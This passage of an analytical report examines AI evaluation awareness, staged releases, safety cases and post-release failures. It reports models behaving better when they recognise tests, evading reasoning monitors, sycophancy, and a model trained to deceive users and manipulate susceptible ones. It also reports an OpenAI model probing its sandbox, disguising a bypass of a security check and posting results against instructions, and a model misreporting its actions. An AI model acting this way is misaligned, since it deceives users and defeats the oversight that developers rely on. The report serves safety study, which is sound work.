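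The two behaviours depend on the agent knowing when the supervisor is present. If it could not tell, and the supervisor was present with probability q, the short route would earn 47 − 30q on average. This is less than the long route's 41 whenever q is above 0.2, so inspecting slightly more than one episode in five would make the long route the better choice every time. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections of this kind, but these work only if the agent cannot recognise them.

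The puzzle gives the agent a clear signal and rewards the shortcut during training. A language model has to infer from less direct clues whether it is in a test. It also has no incentive to learn two behaviours unless its training rewards them differently, for example because graders miss a kind of cheating in some recognisable situations but catch it in others.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

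Developers usually report how often a model mentions being in a test, but this figure can fall even as models get better at recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked the models about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5 percent of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up testing unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3 percent compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. However, asking afterwards may prompt a thought that the model did not have during the task.

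Measurements of activations also show a gap between what models recognize and what they state. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), with one prompt in each pair describing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction along which they could score any new prompt as more or less test-like.

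At each model's best layer, the score put a randomly chosen benchmark question and a randomly chosen prompt from a real user in the right order more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses did not mention being tested, and a prompt's score barely predicted whether the response would. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for randomly chosen directions. The benchmark questions also differed from the users' prompts in topic and style, so part of the separation may have nothing to do with recognising tests.

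To check whether a method can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, researchers need to know when this happens. Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The training used invented documents, edited examples and preference training, not reinforcement learning. They then applied three families of methods to the model's activations, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

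The symbol was an imperfect label. The model used it on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. When the instructions said that the conversation was an evaluation, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3 percent. The model mostly reacted to exam-style questions, so a high recognition rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high rate on another. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easier than real cases in several respects, which makes the poor detection results more worrying.

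### Measurements during training and in new models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, reported that stated awareness of being tested had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Outsiders can look for the same pattern in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes a version from each stage of training.

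In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter version on two sets of harmful requests. The model mentioned being tested about equally often after learning from example answers and after preference training, but substantially more often after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that a model may learn to anticipate what graders reward and become more aware of tests as a by-product, but they did not test this explanation.

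Heidari and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 3.4 percent after training on examples to 3.8 percent after preference training and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.7, 2.5 and 3.2 percent. Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The internal separation between tests and real use existed before any of these stages, improved after training on examples, and then remained stable. The later stages may therefore have changed what the larger model wrote more than what it could recognise.

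Developers' reports in 2026 also describe high awareness of testing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. The company reported only modest effects on behaviour so far but considered the trend worth watching. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of another frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

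The results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard test scores can be to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in at least half the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

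Astra may have scored perfectly because it recognized the test, but it may also have learned to behave better on this kind of task. It does not behave well on every task, since it attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Developers can remove some of the clues that reveal a test by replaying real conversations, which GPT-5.2 took for tests about as rarely as it did live traffic.

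### Weakening the internal signal

To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers can try to suppress it and repeat the safety test. One method, called activation steering, has three steps:

1. Collect activations h from n pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. Average the differences to obtain a direction v = (1/n) × Σ (h_test − h_real).
2. While the model performs the safety test, replace its activations h with h − λv, where λ sets the strength of the change.
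3. Compare its misbehaviour with that of the unaltered model, and with the effect of a random change of the same size.

Anthropic has experimented with suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested since at least 2025, when it published the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. When it did this to Claude Opus 4.6, it found "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but that deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with these representations suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. The unaltered test had therefore somewhat overstated Mythos Preview's safety but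 still ranked it correctly against the other two models.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues measured the effect more precisely in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. They identified the neurons whose activity changed most when the model mentioned a test, then held those neurons at their average level for the rest of its reasoning. In their main experiments, between 12.6 and 51.8 percent of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced that share to at most 1.4 percent.

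QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests after the change. To find out whether this happened because the model had stopped mentioning tests, the team selected questions on which it did not mention a test either before or after the change. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, the refusal rate on these questions still fell from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, so the missing remarks could not explain the fall. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed reduced the rate only to 54.5 percent.

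### What else does the intervention change?

The neurons might encourage refusal directly, in which case suppressing them would make the model less cautious even if its recognition of tests had no effect on behaviour. The Tokyo team checked this by repeating the experiment while protecting a direction in the activations associated with refusing. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The team replaced Δ with

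Δ − (Δ · r) r

The subtracted term is the part of the change along the refusal direction. Mentions of tests remained rare, but the model regained about half of the lost refusals.

The researchers then divided the fall in refusals into three parts. The direct effect on the refusal direction explained 48 to 57 percent, depending on how many neurons they altered. Removing written remarks about tests explained 4 to 10 percent, though the true share could be zero. The remaining 39 to 47 percent came from weaker unstated awareness or from other internal changes. About half of the fall therefore had no clear connection to recognising a test, and a developer who attributed all of it to awareness would overstate the effect of awareness by a factor of about two or more. The direct share could be larger, because a single direction may not capture everything that makes a model refuse.

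Evaluation awareness may also be hard to separate from other traits, such as sycophancy (telling people what they seem to want to hear). In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the model GPT-OSS-20b with features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features linked to scheming. A sycophantic model might behave better when researchers seem to expect good behaviour and worse when they seem to expect scheming, so suppressing its evaluation awareness could change the results in either direction.

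### Must recognition change behaviour?

Even if models recognise tests, sceptics can doubt that this changes their behaviour. A model that knows a maths problem comes from an exam may have no reason to solve it differently. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted or removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. The Mythos 5 experiments also support the sceptics, since the model often attacked even when it said that real people would be harmed.

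Other experiments found larger effects. According to Donnelly and colleagues, 2025 work by Apollo and OpenAI found that adding or removing written reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering models' awareness of tests changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. These results may be consistent with the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found, because awareness may matter for covert actions but not for ordinary questions. Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning also don't show whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test without writing that down.

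A more decisive experiment would give a model two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Researchers would first have to check that the model identified the first version as a test more often than the second, and that removing the clues had not changed the task's difficulty or the incentive to misbehave. If recognising a test improves behaviour, misbehaviour should be more common in the version without clues, and the difference should shrink when the model fails to notice the clues. If the sceptics are right, misbehaviour should be about equally common in both versions.

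This experiment must be large enough to detect a difference that matters. If the misbehaviour rates are p₁ and p₂, a test at the 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. Distinguishing 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 runs of each. Finding no significant difference after 100 runs would therefore be weak evidence for the sceptics, even though a doubling in production could cause a lot of harm.

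After release, developers can also compare the misbehaviour rates they forecast from tests with the rates in production. If a model misbehaves less when it recognises a test, the tests it easily recognises should underestimate the production rate more than the tests it rarely recognises. The comparison would have to use the same model and the same kinds of request, because differences in what users ask can produce the same pattern.

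### Misbehaviour outside the usual tests

Standard tests can miss learned misbehaviour even when the model does not recognise them as tests, because they may never create the situation that triggers it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking in coding environments from its own production training. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the models appeared to behave well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Good behaviour in conversation therefore does not necessarily carry over to tool use. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such models, because the researchers gave the models information about possible hacks and selected environments where hacking would work.

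Misbehaviour can also be limited to certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, and other language models rated them as the users might. The team then trained the model to produce more of the replies that the simulated users liked and fewer of those they disliked, using a fairly simple method, KTO, as a stand-in for more powerful reinforcement learning.

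The researchers created four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in total. In one kind, users asked the model to make a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error. In another, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour when they rewarded it for doing so.

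The team then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the personal details that triggered the behaviour.

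A random sample of the training conversations would have been more revealing. If 2 percent of users are susceptible and the model gives harmful advice to 80 percent of them, the overall rate is 1.6 percent. A sample of 500 conversations would then contain about eight cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.03 percent. A benchmark without susceptible users would reveal no cases, however many questions it contained.

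Attempts to correct the model sometimes made the problem harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Automatic judges flagged openly harmful advice but often missed subtler manipulation like this. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

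The experiment had no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The 2 percent figure was their choice rather than an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. The descriptions of susceptible users initially hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the model still targeted them when the team removed this hint. Companies do train models on user ratings, as OpenAI did for its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, and the experiment shows that feedback from a small group can change how a model treats that group without noticeably changing the model's benchmark scores.

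## How is release staged, and what can stop it?

Some failures appear only when real people and equipment respond to an agent. A developer who cannot reproduce those conditions in a test can still start by limiting how much harm the agent could do, then extend its reach in steps and stop if something goes wrong.

### Decisions without actions

In shadow running, a system receives live data and decides what it would do, but a person or an older system stays in control. For example, a driving policy might process a car's camera images while a human drives, and engineers would compare its choices with the driver's. They can learn whether the software keeps up with live data, copes with missing sensor readings and makes choices an expert would call dangerous, without putting anyone at risk.

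Shadow running has the same weakness as a recorded test set, because the policy never has to recover from its own errors. Disagreements between the policy and the driver can also be hard to interpret. If the policy would have braked where the driver did not, the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have slowed in time or hit the braking car.

The next step is to let the system advise a person, who decides whether to act on each recommendation. Recommendations that are followed have real consequences, but the person can reject any that look dangerous, so the results reflect the performance of the person and the system together. If operators reject the worst 5 percent of recommendations, nobody finds out what those would have done, and the system will act on similar ones once it has direct control.

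### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers chose whether to follow its advice. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40 percent in those cooling systems.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why the companies went further. Operators had learned some better practices from the advice, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

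The later version controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes it goes through four steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that it has low confidence in or that would break the operators' safety limits, and picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
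4. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the controller breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and the local system then returns to its ordinary rules. Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. It was staging the release by how much the controller could adjust, as well as by how many data centres used it.

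Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 percent to around 30 percent. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional training data. But they compared the controller with past performance, so changes in weather, equipment or demand may explain part of the difference. They also do not report how often the controller broke a limit or an operator took over, which would be more useful than the efficiency figures for judging its safety.

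Sources disagree about whether this controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because it may instead have used predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe their own algorithm as reinforcement learning and say its core is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Most of the team worked at DeepMind or Google, so they were in a good position to know. The two labels can also overlap, since the team's algorithm learns from the results of its own decisions but chooses each action by comparing forecasts.

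### An A/B test on two buildings

Luo and colleagues compared their controller with the existing one in live A/B tests at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They worked with Trane, a company that supplies building management systems.

The team had no accurate simulator, so they had to learn and test on the buildings themselves. Before putting their controller in charge, they checked whether its predictions changed sensibly with its actions. The existing controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so a neural network could predict energy use well from the old records while ignoring those settings, and would then have been useless for choosing them. The team found this problem by changing one setting at a time, such as the chilled-water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what experts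 expected.

In the live test, the two controllers took turns, each running the plant on alternate days for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand. Let w(g) be the share of time spent in group g, and let old(g) and new(g) be the average energy use under each controller in that group. The average saving is

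Σ w(g) × [old(g) − new(g)]

This prevents a controller from looking better just because it ran on cooler days.

The new controller used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It always had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of each setting. Another 24 limits applied to results, such as water temperatures, and the controller could only predict whether it would meet those. It met them most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

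The savings may not hold all year, because they were larger in cool weather and at low demand, and the tests took place between the warm and cold seasons. The team also retrained the controller every day and fixed its software during the tests, so the results describe a series of policies. The tests provide much stronger evidence about energy use than a comparison with the past, but weak evidence about rare equipment failures, since they covered only two sites for three months each. Alternating the controllers had one safety benefit, because it made the team practise returning to the old controller dozens of times.

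### What a 1 percent release can reveal

Developers of chat models can stage a release by number of users. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and gives a new model to 1 percent of its users for two days. If those users are typical, the trial covers

100,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 2,000,000 conversations

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about 20 times. For one that occurs once in 10 million, the chance of at least one appearance is

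1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^2,000,000 ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. The table shows how this changes as the release widens:

| Release | Conversations | Expected cases of a 1-in-100,000 fault | Chance that a 1-in-10-million fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for two days | 2 million | 20 | 18% |
| 10% of users for two days | 20 million | 200 | 86% |
| All users for one day | 100 million | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

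The small trial limits the more common fault to about 10 cases a day instead of 1,000. But a fault can go unnoticed. If the developer's monitors and user reports together catch half of all cases, the chance of detecting the rarer fault in the first trial falls to about 10 percent.

A short trial will miss harm that takes time to develop, no matter how many users it includes. For example, a two-day trial would not show that a model makes some people emotionally dependent on it over several weeks. To detect this, the developer would have to follow the same people for weeks, and meanwhile either withhold the model from everyone else or accept that many more people may be harmed before the results arrive.

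An A/B test of the new model against the old needs more data to detect a small change in a rare failure. Suppose the old model fails once in 100,000 conversations and the new one fails twice. With equal groups and a 5 percent significance level, the test needs about 2.4 million conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The two-day trial is slightly too small for that, even though the failure rate has doubled.

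The test can also measure the wrong thing. Users may prefer a model that flatters them, so their ratings may favour the more harmful version. A company that gives those ratings too much weight may then release it, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

A trial represents all users only if the developer chooses participants at random, but companies often choose the first users by what they pay or what they do. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. It released GPT-6.2 in ordinary chat first to people and businesses on certain paid plans, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. In October it had given GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Paying customers probably use a model differently from people on the free plan, so a clean record with paying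 customers is weaker evidence about free users. Robotaxi companies face a similar problem when they expand to a new city.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A developer's employees often use a new model before customers do. They can give it real work with real tools and report problems directly to the people who built it. But they are mostly skilled users doing technical work, so they are unlikely to discover how the model responds to a child or someone in a crisis.

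In July 2026 OpenAI described what it had learned from limited internal use of a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a mathematical conjecture about distances between points. When the model ran into the limits of its sandbox, it often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI has not separated the effect of reinforcement learning on this persistence from that of the rest of the model's training.

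In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public benchmark and post its results only in an internal channel. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model followed those instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox that let it do so. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one and told the user it was getting round the check.

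OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. Many safety controls also judge one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests, designed to resemble the length and content of real tasks.
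- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them.
- It built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. That rating seems lenient if it depended on the timeout, because the same attempt could do more damage next time.

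OpenAI then restored limited access and, over the next several weeks, saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests made it behave more safely in use. This is a good example of what a limited release can achieve, although OpenAI did not publish the number of incidents or the share the monitor caught. The replay also covered only failures OpenAI already knew about.

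### Setting a threshold before the trial

A blocking threshold is a result that automatically prevents the system from moving to the next stage. Trial results are more likely to stop a release if the developer sets these thresholds beforehand, because otherwise staff who want to release the system can explain away each failure as it appears.

Suppose a developer will accept one serious failure per million conversations. In a trial of two million, it expects two failures from a model exactly at that limit. It might decide to stop the release if it sees six or more. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur, gives the chance of stopping:

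| True failure rate | Chance of stopping at 6 or more | Chance of stopping at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million (acceptable) | 2% | 14% |
| 3 per million | 55% | 85% |
| 10 per million | More than 99% | More than 99% |

With the higher threshold, a model three times worse than the limit would pass almost half the time. The lower threshold catches more of these models but also blocks one acceptable model in seven. The developer can reduce both errors only by running a larger trial.

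Thresholds can apply to training and test quality as well as to failures in use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has proposed blocking thresholds based on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises too many tests, its good results no longer justify going further.

### Who can stop a release?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared AI companies' policies and found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate. The companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

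Most of the people who apply these conditions work for the companies or sit on their boards. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists the bodies responsible:

- Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- Google DeepMind's response plans go to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to a safety committee of the board.

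Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it advances. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more people and tools, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group reviews every decision.

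These reviews can also delay training. In August 2026, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and the model's behaviour in smaller runs.

Someone also has to be able to act quickly on an alert. When an OpenAI research model gained internet access during training in September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's later guidelines recommend alerting a person on call and pausing the affected run automatically.

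### What a rollback can undo

A rollback plan sets out how to return to an earlier version and who can order the return. For a chat service, the developer can keep the old model running and direct users back to it. A physical system needs a fallback that can take over safely mid-task, as the ordinary rules did in Google's data centres.

A rollback stops further failures but does not undo past ones. When OpenAI's long-running model publicly submitted its benchmark results, staff quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The model had published a useful method, but leaked personal data would have been just as impossible to recall. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot roll back the model at all.

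### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Passing a list of tests does not establish this on its own. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and discuss how to apply them to advanced AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a coding agent will rarely damage its employees' files. It might argue that the agent rarely attempts a destructive action and that a monitor blocks most of the attempts. The probability of damage in one task is then

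P(damage) = P(attempt) × P(monitor misses it, given an attempt)

If the agent attempts a damaging action in one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, damage occurs in one task per million. But engineers must measure the monitor's miss rate on attempts like those the agent would make. If they measured it on clumsy attacks that they wrote themselves, and the agent disguises its actions as OpenAI's long-running model did, the monitor might miss half of the agent's attempts. Damage would then occur in one task in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer find and challenge the assumption that the test attacks resemble the agent's, but a reviewer without good evidence about disguised attacks still cannot supply the correct miss rate.

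In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

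### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper as reporting that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

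The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That explanation includes no failure rates or numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far the model fell short.

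The decision shows that internal tests can stop a commercially important release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company kept the underlying model and hoped to train it further with reinforcement learning, which could correct the two problems. But if OpenAI keeps training the model until it passes the same tests, passing them will be weaker evidence of how it behaves in situations they do not cover.

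OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety report, in which the company found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The safety report also says that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some experiments, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

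OpenAI held back one model partly because of dishonesty, then released another that was worse than its predecessor at one kind of honest reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, since failing to report an obstacle can be less serious than misreporting an action, but only OpenAI knows what threshold it used. Mowshowitz argues that similar test scores are a sign of falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. Comparing each model only with the last one also risks allowing several small declines to pass and add up to a large one.

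### What the law requires

Laws can require outside approval before a trial, but how much they require depends on what the system does. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has specific rules for testing certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who can get credit. Under Article 60, a developer that tests outside a special regulatory programme must, among other things:

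- submit a testing plan to the national authority and obtain its approval, although silence for 30 days counts as approval where national law allows this
- limit the test to six months, with one possible extension of six more
- obtain informed consent from the people involved and let them withdraw at any time, with a limited exception for law enforcement
- make sure that qualified people oversee the test and that they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions
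- report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it cannot immediately reduce the danger.

The requirement that decisions be reversible suits a system that ranks job applications better than one that acts physically. These rules also generally do not cover a trial of a new general-purpose chat model on 1 percent of its users. Other parts of the Act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer still carries out the evaluation and decides whether to release the model.

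Automated vehicles come under separate rules, some of which involve much more outside checking. A 2022 EU regulation requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before they go on sale. The approval authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety and has the vehicle tested on tracks or roads. It can use simulation results only after checking that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer must also report on safety after release.

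The United States relies more on manufacturers, which certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In 2021 the federal road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which gives outsiders evidence after release. California adds its own stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. The state can refuse or suspend a permit, but much of the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

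For advanced chat models and agents, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, but they do not need the state's approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The risk process it describes covers released models. It covers internal use, where the long-running model's failures appeared, only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

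Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, has asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, Mowshowitz reports. This body could give the companies a common threshold, but it would be less independent than a regulator if they controlled its rules or funding.

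## Which failures appeared only after release?

Some faults get past every stage of testing, and the developer learns of them from users, bystanders or regulators. If a practical test would have caught the fault, developers can add that test. Otherwise, they have to rely on limiting the harm and fixing the fault quickly.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. To make an update, OpenAI's engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result.

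The update of 25 April 2025 combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal for reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

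An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the two replies earn

candid: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering reply gets a higher reward once w is above one third. At w = 0.2 the candid reply still gets more, 0.74 to 0.66, but at w = 0.4 the flattering one does, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each added 0.2 to w would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

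Besides complimenting users, the finished model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

None of OpenAI's tests stopped the release of the sycophantic version. Results on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its launch process.

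Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but it could have affected a great many people, since ChatGPT had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

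### Not measuring, and not listening

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, and it gave its other measurements more weight than the testers' doubts. These mistakes need different remedies.

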